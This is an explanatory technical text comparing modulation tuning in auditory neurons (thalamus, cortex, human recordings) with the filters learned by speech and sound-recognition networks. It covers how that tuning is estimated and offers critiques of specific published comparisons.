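The cleanest evidence for the slowing comes from Miller, Escabí and colleagues (2002), in *Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Lemniscal Auditory Thalamus and Cortex*. They recorded simultaneously from 387 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of anaesthetised cats and the part of the thalamus that sends it input. The average best modulation rate was 32.4 Hz in the thalamus and 16.6 Hz in the cortex, and the average upper cutoff fell from 62.9 to 37.4 Hz. Spectral tuning hardly changed, with average cutoffs of 1.30 and 1.37 cycles per octave. The animals, sound and anaesthetic were the same for both stages, so they cannot explain the difference.

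Most comparisons between stages lack that control. For example, the dataset *Spiking auditory network model and spectro-temporal receptive fields* combines recordings from the auditory nerve, inferior colliculus, thalamus and cortex of anaesthetised cats, but the procedures and sounds differed between studies.

Elhilali, Fritz and colleagues (2004) report in *Dynamics of Precise Spike Timing in Primary Auditory Cortex* that neurons that cannot stay synchronized to a sound much beyond 20 Hz still mark its start with a precision of a few milliseconds. A cortical neuron with a best rate of 8 Hz may therefore still signal precisely when a consonant begins.

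When modulation is too fast for cortex to synchronize with, cortex can still signal it through average activity. *Spectro-Temporal Processing in a Two-Stream Computational Model of Auditory Cortex* reports best rates of 1 to 50 Hz in monkey cortex, with some neurons following modulations up to 200 Hz, and describes synchrony and firing rate as a dual code. Brugge (2009) found something similar in humans, recording responses to click trains in Heschl's gyrus, the fold that contains the primary auditory cortex. One part of the response was locked to the clicks, and another part, not locked to them, appeared at the highest click rates.

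The table collects the ranges by stage.

| Stage | Species and state | Measure | Modulation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve and brainstem | Several species | Fastest synchrony | Above 1,000 Hz | Zheng and Escabi |
| Cochlear nucleus, multipolar cells | Several species | Band-pass tuning | 50–1,000 Hz | Encyclopedia.pub |
| Inferior colliculus | Mouse, awake | Tuning within the range tested | 4–160 Hz | *Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* |
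| Thalamus | Cat, anaesthetised | Mean best rate; mean upper cutoff | 32 Hz; 63 Hz | Miller and colleagues |
| Primary cortex | Cat, anaesthetised | Mean best rate; mean upper cutoff | 17 Hz; 37 Hz | Miller and colleagues |
| Primary cortex | Several species | Sustained synchrony | Up to about 20 Hz | Elhilali and colleagues |
| Auditory cortex | Monkey | Best rates; fastest synchrony | 1–50 Hz; 200 Hz | *Spectro-Temporal Processing in a Two-Stream Computational Model of Auditory Cortex* |

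Whether a model filter with a best rate of 30 Hz counts as "auditory-like" depends on the species and brain area it is compared with. That rate is typical of the cat thalamus, almost twice the cat cortical average, and within the range of monkey cortex.

### Estimating a receptive field

Modulated tones test one rate at a time. To estimate a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), the experimenter instead plays a long, varied sound and records the neuron's response. Miller and colleagues used a dynamic ripple, which is like the drifting ripples in the previous section except that its rate and spacing keep changing. The simplest estimate of the STRF is the average of the spectrograms just before each spike. If energy at 2,000 Hz tends to come 20 milliseconds before a spike, the average has a bright patch at that frequency and delay. If the test sound has no correlations of its own, this average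 is proportional to the STRF.

Speech does have correlations, because neighbouring frequency bands tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a neuron is sensitive to only one band, and a neighbouring band has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The average before each spike will show energy in both, in the ratio 1 to 0.8. Normalised reverse correlation removes this effect by multiplying the average by the inverse of the sound's own correlations:

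$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The correction amplifies noise. If measurement error changes the second entry of the left-hand vector from 0.8 to 0.7, the solution becomes 1.22 and −0.28, and the neighbouring band appears to inhibit the neuron when it has no effect. Researchers limit such errors by smoothing the estimate or forcing small weights towards zero, and they choose the amount of smoothing or shrinkage that lets the estimate best predict responses to held-out sound. Heavy smoothing blurs rapid changes in the STRF, which lowers its apparent upper cutoff.

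The two-dimensional Fourier transform then turns the STRF into a modulation tuning surface:

$$|H(\omega,\Omega)| = \left|\sum_x\sum_\tau h(x,\tau)\,e^{-2\pi i(\omega\tau+\Omega x)}\right|$$

As before, $h$ is the STRF, $\tau$ is the delay, $x$ is the position in octaves, $\omega$ is temporal modulation and $\Omega$ is spectral modulation. Consider an STRF with an excitatory point at a delay of 20 milliseconds and an equal inhibitory point at 60 milliseconds. At each delay, half an octave above and below, there are points of the opposite sign and half the strength. The surface works out as

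$$|H(\omega,\Omega)| = 2\left|\sin(0.04\pi\omega)\right|\,(1-\cos\pi\Omega)$$

The first peak is at 12.5 Hz and 1 cycle per octave because the 40 milliseconds and half octave between excitation and inhibition each equal half a cycle there. Along the temporal axis, the surface is above half its maximum from about 4.2 to 20.8 Hz. Real STRFs have broad patches instead of points, which moves the peak to somewhat slower rates.

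In this example the STRF is a temporal curve multiplied by a spectral curve, so the neuron responds equally to upward and downward sweeps. A slanted STRF would favour one direction. *Idealized Computational Models for Auditory Receptive Fields* cites a finding that about 60% of neurons in the cat inferior colliculus have STRFs that separate into time and frequency parts in this way.

Moving the whole STRF 50 milliseconds later would not change the surface, so two neurons with very different delays can have the same surface. The surface also corresponds only to the synchrony curve. The average of a linear prediction over complete modulation cycles is the same at every modulation rate, so a neuron that signals fast modulation by firing more often would show none of that tuning in its STRF.

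Cortical neurons fit the linear description less well than midbrain neurons do. Atencio, Sharpee and Schreiner (2012), in *Receptive field dimensionality increases from the auditory midbrain to cortex*, found that describing a neuron beyond the midbrain takes more than one STRF, so a single STRF gives only part of its tuning.

### Recordings from human cortex

Most detailed human data come from people with severe epilepsy, in whom surgeons place electrodes to find where seizures start. These electrodes usually record the combined activity of many neurons. Researchers use the strength of electrical activity between about 70 and 150 Hz, called high gamma, to measure how much neurons near the electrode are firing. These are frequencies in the brain signal and are unrelated to the modulation rate of the sound. Researchers measure tuning from how the strength of high gamma activity changes as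 the person listens.

In *Human Superior Temporal Gyrus Organization of Spectrotemporal Modulation Tuning* (2016), Hullett, Hamilton and colleagues recorded from the surface of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain important for understanding speech. Artificial broadband sounds did not produce sustained activity there, so the team estimated STRFs from responses to natural sentences. The back of the gyrus was tuned to fast changes with little variation across frequency, roughly the modulations of consonants. The front was tuned to slow changes with a lot of variation across frequency, roughly the modulations of vowels. In a doctoral thesis, *Functional Organization of Speech Processing Areas*, Hullett calls this arrangement "modulotopic", by analogy with tonotopic maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring audio frequencies.

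Heschl's gyrus lies deeper, inside a fold, so surface electrodes miss it. *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech* (Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues, 2021) reports depth-electrode recordings from eight patients who listened to 20 to 25 minutes of stories. The analysis kept 132 recording sites whose STRFs predicted the response better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.44 between predicted and recorded responses. Tuning to temporal modulation was fastest at the inner, rear end of the gyrus and slowed towards the outer, front end. One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction, but the abstract and discussion both describe a decrease. The left and right hemispheres did not differ, and STRFs from separate halves of the material gave consistent maps.

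The typical response delay ranged from 30 to 200 milliseconds across the gyrus and was longer where tuning was slower. About 39% of sites responded more strongly to speech than to other sounds such as music, coughing and animal calls. The STRFs predicted a much smaller preference for speech than the electrodes recorded, so modulation tuning doesn't fully explain that preference.

The same paper describes the best temporal modulation of a site as a weighted average across rates in its methods section, but as the peak in its results section. These can differ. If a site's tuning has strengths of 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1 at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 Hz, the peak is 4 Hz but the weighted average is 9.75 Hz. A model study that compared the peak of each filter with weighted averages from a brain would therefore find a difference even if the tuning curves were identical.

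Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole auditory cortex in healthy people, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, so it can't record a response that rises and falls nine times a second. Santoro, Moerel and colleagues (2014), in *Encoding of Natural Sounds at Multiple Spectral and Temporal Resolutions*, worked around this by comparing responses to sounds with different modulations. They played one-second clips of speech, music, animals, nature and tools to two groups of five people. They used a model of the auditory system to measure how much energy each clip had at every combination of four temporal modulations (1, 3, 9 and 27 Hz), four spectral modulations (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 cycles per octave) and several audio frequency ranges. They then found the weights on these energies that best predicted the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

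Each model was scored on how well its predicted activity identified which clip a person had heard, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the scanner with the stronger magnet, a model with only the audio frequency content scored 0.69, one with separate temporal and spectral tuning scored 0.72, and the full model, with tuning to combinations of the two, scored 0.78. Modulation therefore adds information, but frequency content alone accounts for a large part of the models' accuracy.

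The map from Santoro and colleagues partly agrees with the electrode data. Regions behind Heschl's gyrus were tuned to fast, spectrally coarse modulations, and regions along and in front of it to slow, spectrally fine ones. The map also shows fast tuning just beside the inner end of Heschl's gyrus, near the fast end in the electrode recordings. *The topography of frequency and time representation in primate auditory cortices* reports a similar pattern from fMRI of three monkeys hearing noise modulated at six rates from 0.5 to 512 Hz, with the fastest tuning towards the inner, rear part of auditory cortex.

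The preferred values from Santoro and colleagues are much coarser than they look on the maps. Their model had only four temporal filters, so a voxel with a preferred rate of "9 Hz" could have a true peak anywhere from about 5 to 16 Hz. The voxel's tuning also describes average activity over a whole clip, so it resembles a rate tuning curve, while the STRF surfaces from electrodes resemble synchrony curves. Researchers call both cortical modulation tuning, but a model filter can match one and not the other.

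Modulation tuning also occurs outside auditory cortex. According to *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, STRFs predicted responses to speech at quick-responding sites in the frontal lobe, with a correlation of 0.39 on average and 0.75 at some sites. A good STRF fit therefore doesn't show that a response comes from auditory cortex.

### When the test sound changes the tuning

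In *Rapid Synaptic Depression Explains Nonlinear Modulation of Spectro-Temporal Tuning*, David, Mesgarani and colleagues (2009) estimated STRFs for the same neurons in primary auditory cortex from continuous speech and from ripple noise. The STRFs differed significantly for about a third of the neurons, usually in the timing of inhibition or overall response strength. The difference came mainly from the coarse temporal structure of the sounds. Simulations reproduced it when the connections feeding a neuron weakened with use. These connections can recover during the gaps in speech, but continuous noise has few gaps.

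A neuron's STRF can differ between sounds even if the neuron itself hasn't changed, because the STRF is the best linear approximation to a nonlinear response, and that approximation depends on the sound. A model filter might therefore look wrong when compared with a ripple-based STRF only because the model's tuning came from speech.

Tones and broadband sounds can lead to opposite conclusions about modulation tuning. Rodriguez et al. (2010) expected inferior colliculus neurons with higher best frequencies to follow faster modulations, based on earlier responses to modulated tones. The STRFs they measured with broadband sounds were instead fast at low best frequencies and much slower at high ones.

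Natural sounds avoid some of these problems but add another, because their features often occur together. A brain area that responds to words might appear to be tuned to slow modulation only because speech has a lot of it. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) tested for this by making synthetic sounds with the same modulation statistics as natural ones. Primary auditory cortex responded almost equally to both versions. Areas beyond it responded quite differently, especially to speech and music, so modulation tuning leaves much of their response unexplained. Liao, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2025) likewise say that linear STRFs have limited ability to predict responses to natural sounds outside primary cortex.

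### When the listener's state changes the tuning

Recent listening also affects tuning. In one experiment, seven patients with electrodes on the brain surface heard sentences that researchers had made unintelligible by removing modulations. They then heard the original sentence, followed by the filtered version again. When the filtered version was repeated, tuning in auditory areas had shifted towards the features of speech, even though the sound was the same.

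*Long lasting context dependence constrains neural encoding models in rodent auditory cortex* measured the electrical responses of single neurons in anaesthetised rats to the same sound after different preceding sounds. The preceding sound sometimes affected the response for 4 seconds or more. Many linear models of cortical neurons cover delays of well under a tenth of a second, so they treat these longer effects as noise.

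Sound level can change a rate tuning curve. *Effects of Cortical Cooling on Sound Processing in Auditory Cortex and Thalamus* describes one neuron in the thalamus of an awake marmoset, a small monkey, that followed modulation up to 32 Hz. Near its hearing threshold, it also responded to faster modulation, but without synchrony. When the sound was 30 decibels louder, it fired only a burst at the start. Cooling the cortex, which reduces the feedback it sends to the thalamus, raised the neuron's threshold from 25 to 35 decibels.

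Anaesthesia is a larger concern, because a lot of the reference data came from anaesthetised animals. *High Spectral and Temporal Acuity in Primary Auditory Cortex of Awake Cats* (Middlebrooks, Javier-Tolentino and colleagues, 2023) notes that most accounts of anaesthetised cortex emphasise low-pass sensitivity to repeated sounds. Awake marmosets have neurons that signal high click rates by firing steadily, without synchronising to the clicks. A model compared only with anaesthetised animals could therefore seem to have too many units with fast rate tuning. Anaesthesia doesn't fully explain slow cortical tuning, though, because *Spectrotemporal Response Properties of Core Auditory Cortex Neurons in Awake Monkey* (Massoudi, Van Wanrooij and colleagues, 2015) found that neurons in awake monkeys were also most sensitive to slow ripples with widely spaced peaks.

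Physiologists often test neurons with fully modulated sounds, although people and animals can detect depths below 5%. A neuron whose firing rate was proportional to the envelope would have a vector strength of 0.025 at a depth of 5%. By the Rayleigh formula, it would need about 4,800 spikes for its synchrony to be significant at p < 0.05, which would take more than a minute and a half at 50 spikes per second. Detecting such modulation quickly requires many neurons, or neurons that exaggerate it. A neural curve measured at full depth is therefore a poor guide to how faint a modulation the animal can hear.

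Differences between individuals remain even when the method is the same. *Stimulus-evoked phase-locked activity along the human auditory pathway strongly varies across individuals* reports such differences in responses that follow the sound at several stages of the pathway. Tuning also varies within a single area. *Spectrotemporal Processing in Spectral Tuning Modules of Cat Primary Auditory Cortex* found that neurons responding to a wide band of audio frequencies had faster best modulation rates than neurons responding to a narrow band. The average measured for that area would therefore depend on the mix of neurons sampled.

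Edwards and Chang (2013) reviewed perception and physiology and argued that human sensitivity to temporal modulation is band-pass rather than low-pass, peaking at syllable rates of about 2 to 5 Hz. They attribute this tuning to the thalamus and cortex, and more to areas beyond primary cortex than to primary cortex itself. If they are right, a model filter tuned to 4 Hz corresponds better to those areas than to the primary cortex of a cat.

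### What single human neurons add

A surface electrode combines the activity of many neurons, so its tuning might not match that of any one of them. Neuropixels probes, thin needles with hundreds of recording points, can be used to check this because they record individual neurons. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023) reports recordings from 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus as people listened to sentences.

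Each site had a dominant type of tuning, such as to certain vowels or the pitch of the voice, but many neurons at the same site responded to something else. Neurons at similar depths in the cortex tended to respond to similar features. Activity at every depth helped predict the high-frequency signal that a surface electrode would record. The surface signal therefore reflects the firing of the neurons below it, but it averages over neurons with different tuning.

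A surface site tuned to 6 Hz in a human map could sit above neurons that mostly peak near 6 Hz, or above one group that peaks at 3 Hz and another at 12 Hz. In the second case, a model with filters at 3 and 12 Hz would match the neurons but not the surface map. Single-neuron data are therefore a better reference for individual filters, which should be compared with the spread of the neurons' tuning as well as its average. Surface recordings and fMRI are better suited to comparisons with the combined activity of a group of filters.

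Many of the 685 neurons responded to sentence onsets, relative pitch or the likelihood of one sound following another. Best modulation rate describes these neurons poorly, so a comparison limited to modulation tuning covers only part of how the human cortex processes speech.

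## Reading tuning directly from a model's filters

Anyone who has a model can compute a filter's modulation tuning from its stored numbers without playing the model a sound, whereas a physiologist has to infer a neuron's receptive field from noisy spikes. If training could set every weight freely, a Fourier transform turns the weights into a tuning curve. If the designers made the filter follow a formula, the tuning comes from the formula's parameters.

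### From a kernel to a tuning curve

Take a kernel that covers $N$ spectrogram frames in one frequency band, with weights $h_0$ to $h_{N-1}$. The strength of its response to modulation rate $f$ is

$$|H(f)| = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} h_n\, e^{-2\pi i f n/R}\right|$$

where $R$ is the number of frames per second, usually 100. This gives a synchrony tuning curve. It stops at half the frame rate, or 50 Hz, because a spectrogram with 100 frames per second cannot represent faster modulation.

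Suppose a kernel has 30 frames in three blocks of 100 milliseconds, with weights of −0.5 in the first block, 1 in the second and −0.5 in the third. A standard Fourier routine returns one value every $100/30$ Hz, or about 3.3 Hz. The largest is at 3.3 Hz, but the true peak is at 4.2 Hz, between two computed points. Adding zeros to the end of the kernel until it is 1,000 frames long gives a value every 0.1 Hz and shows the true peak. The zeros don't change the filter, so its peak stays just as broad. Like the filter in the first section's worked example, this kernel has a second, smaller peak, which is near 15 Hz.

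The weights in this example add up to zero, so the kernel does not respond to a steady sound. If they all had the same sign, the filter would be low-pass, with its largest response at 0 Hz, so it would have an upper cutoff rate but no useful best rate. The two-dimensional transform from the previous section applies to a kernel that also covers several frequency bands, with the kernel in place of the neuron's STRF and spectral modulation measured in cycles per band.

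### Modulation filters inside a phoneme recogniser

*DNN derived filters for processing of modulation spectrum of speech* (Pešán, Burget and colleagues, 2015) describes a speech recogniser that learned its own modulation filters. Its input was a spectrogram with 40 frequency bands. The same small set of filters was applied to every band, reducing a stretch of frames to a few numbers per band. A network with three hidden layers then estimated which phoneme the speaker was producing. The training data were six hours of American English from 32 speakers, with music and babble in the background.

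The standard version of this recogniser used fixed filters, each a cosine that faded towards both ends. With 16 filters spanning 31 frames, the fastest had a rate of about 24 Hz. In the new version, the filters started as random numbers and training adjusted them along with the rest of the network. The table gives the best result for each type of filter.

| Filters | Frames covered | Number of filters in the best set | Phonemes correct |
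|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cosines | 31 | 31 | 55.5% |
| Learned | 31 | 12 | 55.7% |
| Fixed cosines | 61 | 28 | 54.9% |
| Learned | 61 | 8 | 56.1% |

Pešán and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10%, but the best learned set beat the best fixed set by only 0.6 percentage points. The 10% presumably refers to sets of equal size, where learned filters did better, especially when the sets were small. The main benefit is that fewer filters are needed, since eight learned filters did slightly better than 28 to 31 cosines.

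Pešán and colleagues then computed the frequency responses of the eight filters that covered 61 frames. All eight strongly weakened modulations above about 20 Hz, although the frame rate allowed rates up to 50 Hz. Most also suppressed modulations below 1 Hz. Linear discriminant analysis, an earlier technique that finds the filters that best separate labelled speech sounds, had also produced filters that favoured rates near 5 Hz and were almost identical in every frequency band.

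The tuning depended on how many filters the layer had. A single filter became low-pass, passing modulations below 14 Hz, and the recogniser got 26% of phonemes right. With two filters, both were band-pass and accuracy rose to 42.3%. With three, one was low-pass, two were band-pass and accuracy was 47.1%. Because a filter's best rate depends partly on the other filters in the layer, a comparison with hearing should use the whole set.

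Pešán and colleagues describe their filters as "qualitatively consistent" with human sensitivity to modulations and with receptive fields in mammalian auditory cortex. For human sensitivity, they cite a 1928 study of how well listeners notice changes in the intensity of pure tones. The comparison with cortex is stronger, because the filters' 20 Hz cutoff is also roughly where sustained synchrony ends in primary auditory cortex. The cutoff is a poor match for human detection, because listeners can detect much faster modulation.

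The suppression below 1 Hz also has an explanation that doesn't involve hearing. A microphone that boosts some frequencies multiplies the sound in those bands by a constant. After the spectrogram's logarithm, this becomes a constant added to every frame, and a filter whose weights sum to zero removes it. Engineers have used hand-designed band-pass filters for this purpose since the 1990s. A recogniser trained on varied recordings could learn the same solution without resembling the ear.

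### Different filters, same network

There is no nonlinear step between these filters and the weights of the next layer. Pešán and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the other by it doesn't change the network's output. This made training unstable, so they reduced the learning rates of the two layers to a hundredth and a tenth of the usual value. The height of a tuning curve is therefore arbitrary, and only its shape is worth comparing with a neuron's.

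The same reasoning applies to mixtures of filters. Suppose one filter peaks at 4 Hz and another at 8 Hz. Replacing them with their sum and difference, and adjusting the next layer to recover the originals, leaves the network's output unchanged for every sound. But both new filters may have peaks at 4 and 8 Hz, so a histogram of best rates could change a lot. Statements about the whole set of filters are safer. For example, if no filter responds above 20 Hz, no mixture of them does.

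This freedom disappears when a nonlinear function follows each filter, because the next layer can no longer undo the mixture. It also disappears when every filter must fit a formula that mixtures don't satisfy.

### A layer built from wave patches

The layer that Riad and colleagues designed uses such a formula. Each filter is a Gabor function, a wave that fades out in every direction from its centre:

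$$g(t,f)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_t\sigma_f}\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t^2}{\sigma_t^2}+\frac{f^2}{\sigma_f^2}\right)\right] e^{2\pi i F(t\cos\gamma+f\sin\gamma)}$$

Training adjusts four numbers for each filter. The widths $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_f$ set how far the patch extends in time and frequency, $F$ sets how closely the waves are spaced, and $\gamma$ sets their angle. A layer of 64 filters has 256 trained numbers, while 64 unconstrained kernels of the same size would have 63,936. The modulations follow from $F$ and $\gamma$:

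$$\omega = F\cos\gamma \qquad\qquad \Omega = F\sin\gamma$$

Here $\omega$ is the temporal modulation and $\Omega$ is the spectral modulation. The Fourier transform of the filter is a single smooth bump centred on these values. For a modulation of $\nu$ in time and $\mu$ in frequency, the response is

$$|G(\nu,\mu)| = \exp\!\left[-2\pi^2\left(\sigma_t^2(\nu-\omega)^2+\sigma_f^2(\mu-\Omega)^2\right)\right]$$

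Its maximum is always 1, so the arbitrary scaling in the previous example can't occur inside this layer.

For example, suppose $t$ is in frames of 10 milliseconds and $f$ is in mel bands, the frequency bands of the spectrogram. If $F = 0.13$ and $\gamma = 67.4°$, then $\cos\gamma = 5/13$ and $\sin\gamma = 12/13$. This gives an $\omega$ of 0.05 cycles per frame, or 5 Hz, and an $\Omega$ of 0.12 cycles per band, or one cycle every 8.3 bands. One cycle just fits into the kernel, which covers nine bands. The filter responds best to energy peaks that recur five times a second and drift downwards by about 42 bands per second.

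The widths determine how selective the filter is. If $\sigma_t$ is 10 frames, the bump has a standard deviation of $1/(2\pi \times 0.1)$, or 1.6 Hz, along the temporal axis, and the response is above half its maximum from 3.1 to 6.9 Hz. Along the middle band, the weights are 1 at the centre, −0.61 at 100 milliseconds from the centre and 0.14 at 200 milliseconds.

The exponential in the formula is complex, so each filter has two outputs. The real part uses a cosine wave and the imaginary part uses a sine wave, and Riad and colleagues pass both to the next layer. For a steady 5 Hz input pattern, both outputs rise and fall five times a second, like a synchronised neuron. The magnitude of the complex output stays constant, like a neuron that signals the modulation by its average rate.

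Reading $\omega$ and $\Omega$ from the parameters can give the wrong tuning when the patch is narrow. If $\omega$ is 5 Hz and $\Omega$ is 0, reducing $\sigma_t$ from 10 frames to 2 widens the bump to a standard deviation of 8 Hz, so it overlaps its mirror image at −5 Hz. In the real part, the two add up to a single peak at 0 Hz, which makes the output low-pass. In the imaginary part, they partly cancel, and the peak moves to about 8.5 Hz. A plot of the parameters would still show one point at 5 Hz. This probably matters for the trained layer, because Riad and colleagues found that the modulations and widths were mostly small. Computing the Fourier transform of each filter's real and imaginary kernels avoids the problem.

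### Speech detection results

Riad and colleagues applied 64 of these filters to a spectrogram with 64 mel bands and trained the model to distinguish speech from everything else in a recording. The filters fed a layer that shrank their output, followed by two recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next, and a small classifier. The rest of the network received information from the spectrogram only through the filters, so if they had lost a modulation the task needed, accuracy should have dropped.

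The recordings came from AMI, a set of English-language meetings with 180 speakers, and CHiME5, a set of parties in people's homes. The error rate is the total duration of missed speech and false alarms divided by the total duration of speech.

| Input to the network | Error on AMI | Error on CHiME5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 7.7% | 24.1% |
| MFCC (a compressed spectrum used in older recognisers) | 6.3% | 19.6% |
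| SincNet (learned band-pass filters on the waveform) | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| Free filters, random start | 8.0% | 26.5% |
| Free filters, starting as Gabor functions | 7.9% | 26.4% |
| Gabor layer | 5.8% | 19.2% |

The Gabor layer's advantage over SincNet on AMI is small, about seven seconds of error per hour of speech. This gap could easily be noise, since there is only one figure for each system and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. The layer's 2.2-point advantage over free filters of the same size is much more convincing, and a 7.3-point gap on CHiME5 supports it. Free filters initialized as Gabor functions did no better than randomly initialized ones, so the benefit came from keeping the Gabor form throughout training.

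Almost all of the free filters' errors on CHiME5 were false alarms. With the random start, false alarms contributed 25.9 points of error and missed speech 0.6, so the model labelled too much party noise as speech. Researchers should check a model's errors before reading tuning from its weights, because filters from a model that does its task badly are weak evidence of which modulations the task needs.

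### Where the speech filters ended up

The kernel size and frame rate allowed modulations up to 50 Hz, but the learned filters were concentrated at low temporal and spectral modulations. Filters with high spectral modulation tended to have low temporal modulation, and vice versa, which agrees with the pattern in speech.

Riad and colleagues also counted the filters in a "low" region, below 16 Hz and 0.08 cycles per octave. This region contained at most 35% of the filters for either speech detection task, which seems to contradict the concentration at low modulations. The spectral limit probably explains this. A modulation of 0.08 cycles per octave has one cycle every 12.5 octaves, but human hearing covers only about ten. The unit is more likely to be cycles per mel band, in which case the spectral values need converting before they are compared with a neuron's.

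The paper's formula for direction has a similar problem. It gives the share of filters with positive temporal modulation, so an even split between upward and downward sweeps would score 0.5, but the paper interprets a score near 0 as an even split and reports such a score for speech. The calculation probably used the difference between the two counts, but someone repeating the analysis would need to check the code.

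### The comparison with auditory cortex

Riad and colleagues write that their filters for speech detection and speaker recognition are "very similar" to measurements from awake monkeys (Massoudi and colleagues) and awake humans (Hullett and colleagues). They attribute preferred modulations of 0.4 ± 0.55 cycles per octave and 16 ± 11 Hz to both studies, describing them as responses to natural sounds in the superior temporal gyrus.

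These values come from Massoudi and colleagues, who report them as the median and standard deviation for neurons in the core of auditory cortex in two macaques. The sounds were artificial ripples, and the recordings were not from the superior temporal gyrus. Hullett and colleagues did record from that gyrus in people listening to speech, but they found a back-to-front gradient that a single typical value would hide. Khalighinejad and colleagues also found a gradient in Heschl's gyrus, so a claim of similarity to human cortex should name the location.

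The monkey values are also a loose reference because Massoudi and colleagues tested only five temporal rates, from 8 to 40 Hz in steps of 8, and 34% of neurons preferred the slowest. They did not test the most important rates for speech, from 1 to 7 Hz, so a neuron whose true best rate was 3 Hz would appear as an 8 Hz neuron or as unresponsive. The reported spread is also about as large as the design allowed, since neurons spread evenly over the five rates would have a standard deviation of 11.3 Hz. The worked example's 5 Hz filter is within one standard deviation of the median, although no neuron was tested with a 5 Hz ripple.

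The cortical values are close to those for the monkey inferior colliculus, an earlier stage of hearing in the midbrain, which Massoudi and colleagues list as 0.4 ± 0.54 cycles per octave and 16 ± 12 Hz. Filters that matched the cortical values would match the midbrain values almost as well, so the match cannot show that the model resembles cortex in particular. The two areas differed more in how well an STRF predicted responses to animal calls, with a correlation of about 0.45 in the midbrain but below 0.1 in cortex. The cortical STRFs therefore describe those neurons' responses to natural sounds very poorly, which limits what a resemblance to them can show.

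Riad and colleagues also mention high separability as a similarity, but the two studies measured different things. Massoudi and colleagues tested whether each neuron's tuning surface separates into a temporal and a spectral curve, and 93% of those they tested did. Riad and colleagues tested whether the distribution of a whole set of filters separates in this way. Suppose half the filters in a layer prefer 4 Hz with no spectral modulation, and the other half prefer a steady pattern with 1 cycle per octave. Every filter would be separable, but the distribution would not, and it would score only 0.5 on Riad and colleagues' scale, where 1 means fully separable.

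The Sinkhorn distance measures how much effort it takes to turn one set of points into another. It works for sets of different sizes, so it could have been used to compare the learned filters with neurons directly. The paper used it only to compare filters learned for different tasks, including tasks with city noises and bird calls. The filters for the two speech detection datasets were the closest pair, and the speaker filters were the next closest to them. The claim about cortex therefore depends on a description of the distributions of filters and neurons.

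The remaining agreement is qualitative. The learned filters are mostly slow or spectrally coarse, and Hullett and colleagues found that tuning across a gyrus ranges between the same two extremes. Their result was also for speech, which makes it a better reference than the monkey data. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the filters have "the same modulation distributions" as human cortex. The Gabor form allows only a single bump, so it excludes some of the tuning that *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* describes, such as neurons with several separate peaks. A match could therefore partly reflect this restriction.

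### What the weights leave out

A filter's weights describe its response to processed input, not to the sound itself. Both models first take the logarithm of the energy in each band, which changes the modulations. For example, if a sound's amplitude varies four times a second with a depth of 0.8, its envelope after the logarithm contains a 4 Hz component and an 8 Hz component a quarter as large. A filter tuned to exactly 8 Hz will therefore respond to this sound, although its weights show no sensitivity to 4 Hz. Deeper modulation makes the 8 Hz component larger, so the discrepancy depends on the sound. The model of Riad and colleagues also normalises each recording before computing the spectrogram, and the weights do not include this step either.

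A filter's importance also depends on the layers after it. Riad and colleagues gave every filter equal weight when they compared distributions, so a filter with almost no effect on the next layer counted as much as one with a large effect. Weighting each filter by the size of the weights that carry its output forward is an easy improvement, but it is still rough, because two heavily weighted filters with similar tuning can cancel if the next layer subtracts one from the other.

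Later layers can also create tuning that no filter has. Each Gabor kernel covers 1.1 seconds, which is too short to separate modulations of 0.2 and 0.4 Hz, but the recurrent layers can carry information for longer. The network might therefore distinguish the slow alternation of speech and silence in a meeting without any filter tuned to it. A layer that averages over time could instead remove the 5 Hz fluctuations from a filter's output before they affect any decision.

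## Measuring a model's tuning with test sounds

An experimenter can measure a model's tuning as a physiologist measures an animal's, by playing it sounds and recording how each unit responds. The responses reflect every step between the waveform and the unit, including the logarithm and normalisation that a filter's weights leave out. The method works for any unit in any layer and gives results in the same form as published data from neurons and listeners. As in animal experiments, the results depend on the test sounds and the rules for analysing the responses.

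### Recording from every unit

Koumura and colleagues (2019) recorded from networks that took the raw waveform as input. One had 13 layers of 128 units and learned to recognise 18 kinds of animal and environmental sound. It classified each moment of a recording from the previous 0.19 seconds and was right 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Another network, with 12 layers of 64 units, learned to identify 39 categories of speech sound in recorded sentences.

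The test sound was eight seconds of white noise whose amplitude rose and fell as a sine wave. Physiologists often modulate a tone at the neuron's best frequency, but many of the network's units responded to several separate frequencies and had no single best one. The team matched the noise to the average intensity of the training sounds, played it at each modulation rate and recorded the output of every unit. They repeated the measurement with 16 different random noises and averaged the results, because chance fluctuations in any one noise could distort the tuning curves.

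The rate tuning curve is simply each unit's average output at each modulation rate. For the synchrony tuning curve, the team adapted vector strength to a continuous output. Every sample counts as a spike, weighted by the unit's activity at that moment:

$$VS(f)=\frac{\left|\sum_t a(t)\,e^{2\pi i f t/f_s}\right|}{\sum_t a(t)}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the activity at sample $t$, $f$ is the modulation rate and $f_s$ is the number of samples per second. The formula only makes sense if the activity is never negative. Unit activity in this network could go as low as −1, so the team added 1 to every value.

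This constant lowers the vector strength. If a unit's output varies as a sine wave between 0 and 1, its vector strength is 0.5 without the constant and 0.17 with it. If the output varies between 0 and 0.5, the vector strength with the constant is 0.10. The height of a network's synchrony curve therefore cannot be compared with a neuron's, though the position of the peak usually can.

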